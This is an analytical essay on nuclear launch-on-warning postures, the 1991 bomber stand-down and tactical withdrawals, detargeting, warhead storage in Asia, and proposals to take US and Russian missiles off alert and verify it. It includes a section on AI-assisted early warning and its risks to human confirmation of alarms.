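Washington and Moscow came closest to discussing whether both should give up launch on warning in the spring of 1970, at talks on limiting strategic arms. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, remarked that new warning systems would let governments launch the missiles in their silos before the enemy's missiles struck. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, replied that relying on such signals would be very dangerous. On 19 May he cited the US defence secretary's hope that no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy. The senior Soviet officer on the delegation, Nikolai Ogarkov, suggested that American military manuals already assumed it. Blair's memories of the early 1970s indicate that Ogarkov was close to the truth.

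Smith may have been sincere, but he could not have proved it to the Soviets. A state that plans to ride out an attack still wants satellites and radars, to learn who attacked and with what. It may also keep its missiles ready, as the Soviet Union did. In the late 1970s American intelligence concluded that up to 70% of Soviet land-based missiles could launch within about three minutes. Blair thought that launch on warning later became central to Soviet strategy. Pavel Podvig, a historian of the Soviet arsenal, holds that the Soviet Union never had such a posture. By his account, the missiles could fire about as quickly after a nuclear strike had hit them. The ability to launch within three minutes is therefore consistent with a plan to launch on warning or a plan to ride out an attack.

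Breakout time for this promise is therefore close to zero. A leader who sincerely renounced the option could change his mind while the warheads were in flight, and his rival would find out when the silos opened. If no alarm went off during a crisis, no one could tell whether a government had kept its word. Rivals do sometimes exchange such promises. In 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, although crews could reportedly restore the targets in about ten seconds.

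### Forty years of needing it less

American presidents have instead tried to depend less on launch on warning. In 1979 the Pentagon called launch under attack an interim measure to strengthen deterrence until American missiles were less vulnerable. In 1981 President Reagan directed that the United States not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but keep Soviet planners uncertain about how it would respond.

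President Obama's guidance of June 2013 went a little further. It directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in planning, while keeping the ability to do it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the stated reason was that a disarming surprise attack had become much less likely. The guidance did not take any missiles off alert, a step the administration had already rejected in 2010. The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* called the changes to the American posture relatively small, but the Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* still objected to the provision and was sceptical of the reason given for it.

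The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) sets out the Biden administration's position. The United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but "does not depend on" doing so for a credible response, and the Pentagon is to continue reducing any pressure to launch. The silo missiles remain on day-to-day alert. This position is close to Reagan's 43 years earlier. Keeping the ability ready causes a president little trouble in peacetime, while giving it up would bring a fight with the Pentagon and Congress.

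The Trump administration is now rewriting the guidance, and officials previewed the changes in August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants limited nuclear options for regional wars, with more emphasis on tactical weapons. NBC News reported that the review would also put less weight on damage limitation, meaning the ability to destroy or intercept an enemy's nuclear forces before they can do harm. That shift could indirectly affect launch under attack, because one of the original reasons for firing quickly was to hit enemy missiles and bases before the enemy could use them. But neither Colby nor Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, discussed strategic forces at length, so the future of launch under attack is unclear.

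### Russia and China

Russia treats a warning as sufficient grounds for a nuclear response. Its published doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. Putin last revised the doctrine on 19 November 2024, according to Belkin (2026), in *Пентагон готовит новую ядерную стратегию против России и Китая*. The new edition added mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones that cross the border. These conditions permit a launch without requiring one, so they leave roughly the same uncertainty as the American formula.

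China is moving towards launch on warning from a slower posture, having traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. The Pentagon says China is building an early-warning counterstrike capability, which it considers similar to launch on warning. Its 2025 report on the Chinese military, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, judged that China "probably made progress" towards this capability in 2024 and would keep training for it through the decade. The Heritage Foundation repeats the report's estimate that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, very likely for this purpose. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads in total.

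The Pentagon's figures, as summarised by Erickson (2025), allow a rough sum. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. For a thirty-minute flight, that leaves

$$30 - 4 = 26$$

minutes for confirming the attack, reaching the leadership, deciding and launching. A submarine in the western Pacific could cut the flight time by half or more. These are American estimates of a secret system, and a satellite alert does not confirm an attack. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that the sensors and the command chain reveal more about the change in Chinese doctrine than the growing number of warheads does. Chinese strategists need not see a break with their policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A 2013 text from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science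 held that firing after confirming an enemy launch would be consistent with it.

Part of the motive is fear of American AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that AI could help the United States find and strike China's missiles. Klare and Liang argued that such fear could push a state towards launch on warning, and Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, agree. An American promise to ride out an attack would do little to reassure Beijing, because it fears an American first strike more than a hasty American response.

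### Retaliation over days

Brown and Lewis propose a way for a president to slow down without needing the other side's trust. The president would issue new guidance, replacing the requirement for a prompt response with options that assume American forces wait days or longer before retaliating. The military would deploy and exercise on that assumption, and would need to be able to draw up new options during a crisis instead of offering only existing plans. Some forces, particularly submarines, would stay on alert, but their purpose would be to give the president time to confirm that an attack was real and determine how large it was and who had launched it.

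The proposal aims to change the habits that make a quick launch likely. A staff that has rehearsed only a twelve-minute decision will present the president with one, even if the official guidance is not to depend on a quick launch. If the staff rehearsed a three-day decision, they would also discover what they lacked, such as working communications on the second day. A rival might notice some of this in exercises and budgets, which would give it more evidence than a spoken promise.

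One state sets this limit for itself, and the next president could quickly cancel it. The limit also depends on a command system that can survive a first strike. Blair thought planners had turned to launch on warning because the command system was too vulnerable. Without funding for a survivable system, officers would have good reason to keep preparing to launch on warning.

### AI in the warning centre

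AI might improve warning without any change in doctrine. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that automation, used well, could give leaders more time in a crisis, partly because software can process huge amounts of sensor data quickly. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) draws on their work and adds that better accuracy would reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

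Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that leaders would get the extra minutes. A system can be highly accurate in tests and still report an attack that is not happening, and one such report could be enough to start a war, so staff have to check every alarm. If the software detects a launch three minutes sooner but staff need four minutes to confirm it, the leader has lost a minute. Opaque software makes the check slower because officers want to know why it reached its conclusion, and a neural network may not provide an explanation they can use.

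Rare errors are also hard to rule out in advance. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases in a row without an error. They have records of many missile tests and space launches, but none of a nuclear missile attack. The known false alarms are little help as training data because each had a different cause: a training scenario, a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket. Software might well have caught the chip's error in 1980, because the numbers on the screen were absurd. Whether software would have recognised the sunlight in 1983 is less clear, because nobody yet knew that sunlight could cause a false alarm.

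AI could also weaken the practice of checking one source against another, which stopped the American alarms. The Jamestown Foundation finds that Chinese experts are interested in fusing data from different kinds of sensor and optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It warns that this could undermine the requirement for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor. Fusion software would sit where the faults of 1979 and 1980 occurred, between all the sensors and the people who need to compare them. Officers could guard against this by keeping the raw readings in view and treating the software's output as one more source, though this would use up some of the time the software saved. The foundation also thinks China is unlikely to keep automated retaliation under such a system.

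Commanders might use up whatever minutes remained. Amoroso and colleagues describe a reported case of this in Gaza, where no incoming missile set a deadline. According to the magazines +972 and Local Call, targeting software raised the Israeli army's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Sources told the magazines that officers were judged by the number of targets they produced, and that one officer spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike. The same could happen with nuclear warning if planners treated earlier detection as a chance to fire sooner or to add steps to the attack plan. A rule reserving the saved minutes for the leader would prevent this, but only in a government that wanted the rule, and a rival could not check that either.

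## The 1991 stand-down and other slower postures adopted without a treaty

A limit that involves moving weapons is harder to break than a leader's promise to ride out an attack, because someone has to bring the weapons back, whereas the leader only has to change his mind. In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union took their bombers off alert and began to withdraw thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, through two televised announcements eight days apart. These announcements, and the additions both sides made in early 1992, are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

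### Bush's order and Gorbachev's reply

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered all American strategic bombers to stand down from alert. Armed bombers had waited beside American runways, with their crews close by, since 1957. Bush also took off alert 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States already planned to retire under the START treaty, signed that July. He ordered the navy to unload its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range and meant for use in battle, from surface ships, attack submarines and maritime aircraft. He ordered the army to scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles.

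Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October that Soviet heavy bombers would also come off alert and their weapons would go into military depots. He stood down 503 land-based missiles. Tactical weapons would be removed from the fleet and stored or destroyed, and air-defence warheads would move from their units to central bases. Boris Yeltsin took over these promises when the Soviet Union broke up that December.

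Over the following years, the number of strategic warheads on alert fell steeply. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012) quotes Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, as saying that the Soviet Union ended the Cold War with 12,000 strategic weapons, most of them on alert, and that Russia had about 2,000 on alert in 1999. The United States had a little over 2,300 on alert in 1998. The 1991 orders account for only part of this decline. Treaties retired many of the missiles, and Russia ran short of money, so by 2002 its missile submarines made no patrols.

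Bush refused to negotiate, although NATO had wanted to make the removal of its nuclear artillery shells depend on talks with Moscow. He argued that talks "would only perpetuate these systems", and START had taken nine years. He also had reason to hurry. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, Soviet warheads were scattered across republics that were about to become independent, and it was unclear who would be in the Kremlin to ratify a treaty. The United States also gave up little militarily, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July and shells fired from West Germany would have landed on countries that were no longer enemies.

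In December 1989 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a reason not to withdraw nuclear weapons from ships. He warned Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, in a letter that putting them back "in a period of rising tensions" could send an exaggerated signal to anyone watching. Powell carried out the withdrawal anyway in 1991. Kristensen and McKinzie regard this as a sign that such fears are overdone, and add that none of the slower postures adopted since has proved destabilising.

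Powell may have been right both times. He had warned about what would happen in a crisis, and by the autumn of 1991 a crisis between Washington and Moscow had become much less likely. The decade after the withdrawal was calm, so it could not test whether reloading during a crisis would be safe.

The stand-down did not extend the president's twelve-minute deadline, because that deadline comes from missiles, and most of those stayed ready. But since 1991 no armed bombers have waited on the runways, so a false alarm can no longer lead their crews to start the engines, as one did in June 1980. Kristensen and McKinzie estimate that rearming the American bombers would take a few days, during which Russia would have a good chance of noticing. In October 1962, a Soviet submarine captain who was out of touch with Moscow had a nuclear torpedo aboard while American ships dropped practice charges around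 him. The withdrawal at sea ended this form of delegation, since a captain without such a weapon cannot be left to decide whether to use it.

### Promises without inspectors

The 1991 announcements provided for no inspections. This hardly mattered for the bombers, since satellites can photograph aircraft on alert pads and convoys leaving a weapons store, but they can't see a warhead in a ship's magazine. In July 1989 Cochran and his Soviet colleagues detected a warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea by putting a radiation detector on the launch tube that held it. But a navy that wanted to check its rival's fleet this way would have had to let the rival aboard its own ships, and the US Navy refused on principle to confirm or deny where its nuclear weapons were.

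Nobody counted the Soviet tactical warheads before the promised cuts, and nobody outside Russia counted them afterwards. In 2004 a senior State Department official said that Russia had not fully kept its word. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill that created no obligations. Both statements could be true, and without an agreed text or a baseline count, the two governments could not settle the dispute.

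The dispute has since grown. In December 2025 Russia said it had moved nuclear weapons to Belarus, according to *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), a statement to the Senate by the general who commands American bombers and silo missiles. Vladimir Putin had announced the first deliveries in June 2023. If the announcements are accurate, the deliveries undo part of the earlier withdrawal, which had moved Soviet tactical weapons from Belarus to Russia by the spring of 1992.

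The United States is moving the same way. After 1991 the US Navy kept a nuclear cruise missile in storage ashore in case submarines needed it again, and in 2010 the Obama administration decided to retire it. In 2023 Congress ordered a new one, which would put the kind of weapon Bush removed back at sea. Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) predicts that the Pentagon's current review of nuclear guidance will lead to more types of tactical weapon.

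The bomber stand-down has lasted better. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin put his nuclear forces on what he called a special mode of combat duty. American officials said they saw no change in what those forces were doing, and the United States did not raise its own alert level. Russian heavy bombers have fired conventional missiles at Ukraine throughout the war, but as far as is publicly known, neither Russia nor the United States has loaded nuclear weapons onto its bombers and put them back on alert. That counts as keeping a limit through a serious confrontation, though a proxy war strains it less than direct fighting between the two countries would.

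### Preparing to put bombers back on alert

The US Air Force has prepared to return its bombers to alert but has not ordered it. In October 2017, The Washington Times (2017) relayed a report that the service was preparing to put nuclear-armed B-52s on 24-hour alert, with loaded aircraft again parked in unused areas beside the runways. *No, the USAF Hasn’t Put its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert* (Trevithick, 2017) pointed out that no order had come. In 2023, a commission appointed by Congress went further and recommended planning to keep some future bombers on continuous alert. American bombers still carry no nuclear weapons from day to day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026).

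Since then, the time needed to reverse the stand-down has probably been shrinking. In 2012 only two of the three American strategic bomber bases stored nuclear weapons. The Air Force now plans new storage and handling buildings at five bases, so some crews would no longer have to wait for deliveries from central depots. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. To comply with it, the Air Force had made 30 of its 76 B-52s unable to carry nuclear weapons. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the command in charge is prepared to convert them back if the president orders it. The original conversion removed a switch and a connection box, capped some wires and added a cover plate. Russia complained in 2018 that this looked easy to undo.

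Keeping bombers on nuclear alert would be a strain, even if they can already carry the weapons. Davis puts B-52 availability at 53%, a ten-year high, or about 40 aircraft. Mechanics strip parts from some bombers to keep others flying. Air Force officials have also warned that alert duty would need more people and buildings.

Supporters of an alert reply that parked bombers are easy targets. Ukraine showed this in June 2025, when its drones hit Russian heavy bombers at airfields thousands of kilometres apart. An alert would not have saved those aircraft, because the drones came from trucks nearby and the crews had no warning. But it might save bombers from a missile attack that satellites detected on its way.

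In August 2026 Elbridge Colby of the Pentagon said he had "no announcement of any kind of change" to make on nuclear policy. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that the Pentagon will not publish its review. Russia and China would therefore have to detect a new bomber alert by watching the runways, which they can do.

### NATO's aircraft and Britain's submarine

NATO relaxed the readiness requirements for its nuclear-capable fighter-bombers in two steps. During the Cold War, some of them stood ready to take off within minutes. The alliance began measuring their readiness in weeks in 1995 and in months in 2002. By 2012, according to Kristensen and McKinzie's description of the plans, American and allied squadrons had to be able to go on nuclear alert within 30, 180 or 365 days, depending on the unit.

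The change became possible when the threat of a sudden armoured attack disappeared. The last Russian troops left Germany in 1994. NATO slowed down on its own, without asking Moscow for anything in return.

The bombs at the European bases are still stored a few metres below the aircraft, in vaults under the shelter floors. Much of the delay in preparing a nuclear mission comes from training and certifying the people who would fly it. Crews could load a bomb with the shelter doors shut, and no inspector has ever checked for this. Kristensen and McKinzie think Russia would probably detect the activity around the loading, which is plausible for a whole squadron but less so for a few aircraft.

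It is unclear whether the 2002 standard still applies. In June 2024 Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, told a British newspaper that members were discussing whether to take more nuclear weapons out of storage and place them on standby. NATO does not publish the readiness of individual squadrons, so it could shorten their readiness time from months back to weeks without announcing it.

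The choice was easier for Britain, which keeps one missile submarine at sea at all times. In 1998 the government announced that the submarine would normally be at a "notice to fire" measured in days, compared with a few minutes during the Cold War. A prime minister would lose little by waiting, because an enemy who cannot find the submarine cannot destroy its missiles.

In the same defence review, the government accepted a delay that left the submarine hidden, but decided against ending continuous patrols or storing the warheads ashore. Sending a submarine out of port or loading its warheads in a crisis might look like preparation for war, and the submarine would be easy to destroy before it sailed.

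A rival cannot verify Britain's delay, because the submarine's safety depends on keeping its location secret, and its notice to fire depends on crew routines and communications that no satellite can photograph. Russia has little reason to care, since a British launch would do the same damage after three days as after three minutes. The rule protects Britain against launching in haste. In a 2021 review, the government repeated its promise of several days' notice, but also raised the ceiling on British warheads to 260 and stopped publishing how many each submarine carries.

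### Aiming at the ocean

In January 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. This changed only a setting in the guidance computers. American technicians replaced the coordinates of Russian targets with points in the open ocean, so that a missile launched by accident would fall into the sea. Britain made a similar agreement with Russia a month later, and China and the United States followed in 1998.

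The missiles stayed on alert, with warheads attached and crews at their posts. According to an official history of Strategic Command quoted by Kristensen and McKinzie, the command accepted the idea because it was easy to reverse and had "no deterrent or war fighting impact". Even by the history's estimate, crews could restore the targets within minutes. Those minutes add nothing to a leader's decision time, because crews can select a target while they prepare to launch.

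Checking the coordinates would have required access to the guidance computers, which hold some of the most secret data either country has. Even that access would have helped little, because the coordinates could be changed within minutes of an inspection.

The one practical benefit, protection against an accidental launch, was also doubtful for Russian missiles. Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that a Russian missile fired by accident would automatically switch back to its wartime target. If they were right, the agreement protected only Russians from an accidental launch.

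Detargeting was a diplomatic success and has outlived most of the treaties of its time. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared in 2000 that none of their weapons were targeted at any state. They left the pledge out of their joint statement in 2010 but repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Nobody outside the missile forces can tell whether any target coordinates changed because of the invasion.

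### Warheads in storage

China, India and Pakistan long had slower postures than any of these. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that China had 240 warheads, Pakistan 100 and India 90, and that none was mounted on a missile or aircraft ready for use. Before launching, a government would have had to take the warheads out of storage and fit them.

China, India and Pakistan each decided separately to keep their nuclear weapons in storage. China and India had both promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so they planned to retaliate after an attack and did not need to launch within minutes. Storage also kept the weapons under political control. In India, civilian scientists held much of the nuclear material while the armed forces held the missiles. Pakistan's leaders worried about theft and mutiny as well as India. In 2001 Pakistan told the United Nations that there was "simply no justification"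 for the recognised nuclear powers to keep their missiles on alert.

China has moved furthest from the old practice, as part of its shift towards launch on warning. Gebara (2026), an Air Force general testifying to Congress, repeats the estimate of more than 100 loaded silos, but a missile in a silo may not carry a warhead. In June 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly counts of nuclear forces, estimated that China might now keep about two dozen warheads on missiles in peacetime.

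If every loaded silo held an armed missile, the number would be at least four times as high. Satellite images can show a missile arriving at a silo but not whether it carries a live warhead, so both estimates may be honest readings of the same images. In a crisis, this uncertainty would force American planners to assume that the missiles were armed, and China would get no credit for any restraint it still practised.

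Submarines give countries that store warheads separately from their missiles a reason to stop. A submarine on patrol cannot return to a depot to collect warheads, so its missiles must already be armed to deter an attack. China has put missile submarines on regular patrol, and India announced its first deterrent patrol in 2018. A submarine that can survive an attack also lets a leader wait before retaliating, as Britain's does. India and China may therefore have more armed missiles but less need to fire them quickly.

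India is adopting land-based missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that protect a missile on its truck and let a crew fire it sooner. SIPRI noted in 2025 that this design would let India transport the missiles with warheads already fitted, and that India might do so in peacetime once they enter service. India has not said that it keeps warheads on any of its land-based missiles. Fear of a more capable Chinese force would be as good a reason to start as anything Pakistan does.

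Pakistan has developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 70 kilometres, to stop Indian tanks on the battlefield. The missile and its warhead have to reach the front before the tanks do, which would push the army to take warheads out of storage early in a war. There is no public evidence that Pakistan keeps warheads on missiles in peacetime.

India and Pakistan have had more crises than any other pair of nuclear rivals in recent decades, which makes them the best test of whether warheads stay separate from launchers under pressure. The record is mixed. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to Clinton, later wrote that during the Kargil war of 1999 American intelligence had found signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. Pakistani officials denied it. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Pakistan's military indicated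 that the body in charge of nuclear weapons would meet, but the defence minister then said no meeting was planned. Neither government is publicly known to have moved warheads to its launchers. If the warheads stayed in storage, each leader had at least the hours needed to move and fit them before a nuclear missile could be launched, even though missiles from either country can reach the other in about ten minutes or less.

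## Proposals to take missiles off alert

India and Pakistan may have stored their warheads apart from their missiles through all their crises, which would have delayed any launch. The United States and Russia have never accepted such a delay for the long-range missiles they meant to keep. Scientists and retired officers have urged them to accept one since the 1990s, because nobody can respond to a false alarm with a missile that takes a day to prepare. Two successful presidential candidates, three former heads of US Strategic Command and most members of the United Nations have backed some version of the idea.

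### The proposals

The best-known plan is in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, published in *Scientific American* in November 1997. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) estimated that the United States and Russia could fire more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour. They worried most about Russia, which was so short of money that it usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea and kept nearly all its truck-mounted missiles in garages. Its generals apparently feared that they could fire only tens of missiles in response to an American first strike. Western submarines patrolled about 3,200 kilometres from Moscow, so Russia had less than fifteen minutes to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the order.

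Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to move first. It would withdraw the roughly 900 warheads best able to destroy Russian silos, immobilise its Minuteman missiles and halve the number of missile submarines normally at sea. The submarines still on patrol would need about a day to prepare to fire. Blair and colleagues expected Russia to follow, as Gorbachev had followed Bush in 1991, because Russia's main reason for launching quickly was its fear of losing its missiles.

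In 2012 a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero went further, proposing to scrap the silo missiles and keep the remaining weapons in a state where an attack would take 24 to 72 hours to prepare. The commission's chairman, General James Cartwright, had run Strategic Command from 2004 to 2007.

Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for the same thing at the United Nations. In 2007 the General Assembly voted 139 to 3 for its first resolution asking nuclear states to lower the operational readiness of their weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against. The Assembly has passed similar resolutions since, but none of them are binding. *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert*, a summary of a meeting held while the Obama administration was reviewing its nuclear policy, reports that experts from non-nuclear states insisted that their interest in the matter was legitimate.

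### From a pin to a depot

Each physical measure would delay a launch because crews would have to undo it first. Blair estimates the delay for several of them in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*. Karas (2001) compares their costs and risks in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons. The idea of burying silos comes from the physicist Richard Garwin, who in *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (1997) proposed covering them with 20 metres of earth.

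| Measure | What crews must do before launch | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned safety switch | Enter each silo, remove the pin and close the switch that lets the engines ignite | About a day for most of the force |
| Soil over the silo | Clear away enough earth for the lid to open | Some hours for each silo, with bulldozers nearby |
| Removed guidance unit | Bring the unit back and install it | Probably days to weeks |
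| Warheads in neighbouring silos | Move each warhead across and fit it to its missile | Days to weeks |
| Warheads in central depots | Transport the warheads to the missile fields and fit them | Weeks to months |

Each delay can be measured as the time to ready one missile or the time to ready the whole force. Karas estimates that refitting warheads would take hours to days for a single missile and weeks to months for tens or hundreds. At one missile a day, refitting the missiles in 400 American silos would take more than a year. The time for a single missile matters most for preventing a mistaken launch, since one missile is enough for a disaster. The time for the whole force determines how much a country could gain by starting to ready its missiles early in a crisis.

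Some measures suit only one country. The lids on Russian silos open with high-pressure gas, and Blair and colleagues suggested removing the device that makes the gas, so that crews would need a large crane to open the lids. Russian specialists also considered replacing the pointed nose cones with flat covers that would shelter the warheads but keep the missiles from flying. They resisted removing the warheads, saying Russia had too few places to store them.

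### How a rival would check

Pins are probably the cheapest measure and among the hardest to check. An inspector would have to climb into the silo, and a crew could pull the pin after the inspector left. Satellites might detect maintenance trucks visiting hundreds of silos on the same day, but a few visits would look routine. Blair claims only that this step can be verified to a modest degree.

Garwin proposed putting sensors in the soil heaped over a silo, which would report every minute or so that nobody had disturbed it. The signals would use authentication methods developed for monitoring the nuclear test ban, to stop the host country from faking them. Karas was less enthusiastic, because a country could build a false mound, so satellite photographs alone would not be enough for verification, and because crews would have to dig out a silo whenever its missile needed repair. The digging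 would be a greater burden for Russia, whose old liquid-fuelled missiles were likely to need more and more maintenance.

If a missile's guidance unit were removed, an inspector could see that it was missing but would need detailed design information to know whether the missile had a spare. Karas suggests monitoring the silo lids remotely, which would work if crews could not replace the unit without opening the lid. This would work less well for garages, because someone could carry a small part in through a wall or floor.

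Taking submarine missiles off alert is harder still. American crews could remove guidance units and store them on board, but Russia could not tell whether they had put them back. Russian crews cannot reach their missiles from inside the submarine. Alternatively, American submarines could stay at least a day's sailing out of range of Russia. Garwin designed a way to check this. Russia would name one submarine, which would rise to communication depth within thirty minutes and relay a coded satellite signal. The signal's arrival times at several satellites would reveal the submarine's position, while the other submarines stayed hidden. Fetter (1998), in *Future Directions in Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, expected the US Navy to resist such schemes. Russia would also need to make these checks more or less continuously, including during a crisis, when a navy would be least willing to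 respond.

Removed warheads are the easiest case, because inspectors can look under a nose cone and find it empty. They don't have to look under all of them. Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, gives the formula for sampling a warhead store, and it works equally well for missiles. If a fraction *f* of the missiles secretly carry warheads and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

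$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Sampling is much more likely to expose a large violation than a small one. If a tenth of the missiles are illegally armed, thirty checks will find at least one of them 96% of the time. If only five missiles in 400 are armed, the chance falls to about 31%.

### What ended with New START

Karas planned to rely on existing inspections under the 1991 START treaty, in which visiting officers picked a missile and counted its warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed up to eighteen inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. If a tenth of a force's missiles were illegally armed, ten checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one. That is adequate for enforcing a limit on numbers over several years, but slow for detecting missiles while crews are arming them.

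The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START the following February. The regular exchanges of data on each missile and bomber also ended. No working inspection system remained when the treaty expired in February 2026, but the expiry removed the legal basis for restarting inspections. It also ended the two countries' promises not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide forces from them.

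The end of New START inspections made little difference to proposals to block launches with pins or change crew procedures, which the treaty never covered. It most affected proposals to remove warheads from missiles. Satellites can still photograph a convoy or an open silo, but neither the United States nor Russia now has the right to look under the other's nose cones for warheads. Negotiators who wanted to remove warheads would first have to restore roughly the inspections that began in 2011, and probably add faster ones.

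### Blair's verification paradox

Blair points out that deeper de-alerting is easier to verify, but that verification also matters more. It is easier to confirm that a nose cone is empty than that a switch is pinned. But if both countries have moved their warheads into a few depots, a handful of hidden weapons could destroy an entire stockpile.

If each side kept its whole arsenal in ten depots, and destroying a depot took two warheads, either side could disarm the other with twenty hidden warheads. Today twenty extra warheads would make almost no difference, because each country has had about 900 on alert in recent years and spreads its missiles over hundreds of silos and vehicles.

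Blair therefore attaches conditions to storing warheads in depots. Inspectors would have to account for every warhead. The five recognised nuclear powers, and perhaps others, would have to take part, because even a small third arsenal could threaten the depots. The countries would need a strict procedure for re-alerting and perhaps limits on conventional forces, and the depots should be able to withstand a small nuclear attack.

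The first condition is far from being met. Fetter notes that in 1992 the CIA estimated the Russian stockpile at 30,000 weapons, give or take 5,000. Inspectors could examine production records, and measurements inside an old graphite reactor can show how much plutonium it made to within about 5%. But an error of 5% in the material for 30,000 warheads would be enough for 1,500 warheads.

An intermediate plan avoids much of the danger of the depot plan by keeping the warheads dispersed. Blair would put 225 unarmed Minuteman missiles in half the silos and their warheads in the other half, with a similar arrangement in submarine tubes. Including some bomber weapons, each country would have a reserve of about 500 warheads that took days to weeks to prepare. A hidden warhead might then destroy one silo instead of a large part of the stockpile. The extreme danger in the depot plan thus comes more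 from concentrating the warheads than from the length of the delay.

In April 1999 a Pentagon official, Ted Warner, used the same tension to reject the whole idea. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, he told Congress that many of the measures were impossible to verify, and that reversing the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, in a crisis would be highly destabilising. *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* concedes that advocates invite this reply when they define de-alerting only as a physical block on launching. It recommends treating de-alerting as a wider shift towards retaliating after an attack. A change of plans requires less inspection only because there is less to inspect, and a government can reverse it as quickly as it can abandon a promise not to launch on warning.

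### The danger in reversing it

Critics of de-alerting usually describe a crisis in which both sides have taken their missiles off alert. One side begins to ready them, and the other notices and does the same. Whoever finishes first can, for a time, strike a rival that cannot respond in kind. Even a government with no wish to attack might strike because it expects its rival to do so.

Bailey and Barish (1998), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another American weapons laboratory, argued in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* that making missiles slower to launch increases what an opponent could gain from a first strike. The opponent might have hidden weapons, might have kept some missiles on alert, or might ready its missiles faster. The United States might hesitate to re-alert for fear of provoking an attack, and its hesitation would make the attack more tempting.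 Each country would also keep practising faster ways to return its weapons to alert, perhaps at the expense of safety.

Kristensen and McKinzie object that this argument seems to assume the United States would slow down alone. Their objection is partly fair, because under most proposals both sides would eventually slow down, but Blair and colleagues did ask Washington to start by itself. The critics' warning about hidden weapons also applies to a mutual agreement.

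A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also objected that if the problem was Russia's poor warning system, slowing American missiles would not repair it. In its October 1998 report, quoted by Brown and Lewis, the board called it "unwise in the extreme" to weaken the stability of the force because of that problem. Blair and colleagues, by contrast, expected slower American missiles to help by reducing Russia's fear of a first strike. But this benefit depends on how Russia reacts, and Russian officials had shown little interest.

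Karas is more sympathetic. He compares de-alerting to two gunslingers who leave their guns with the barman before playing cards. They can still fetch the guns and fight, but they have time to reconsider on the way. Karas then checks whether any measure is visible to the other side, affordable, compatible with the arms treaties, equally quick for both countries to reverse, and safe for the forces that have to survive an attack. Applying these criteria strictly, he finds none that convincingly passes.

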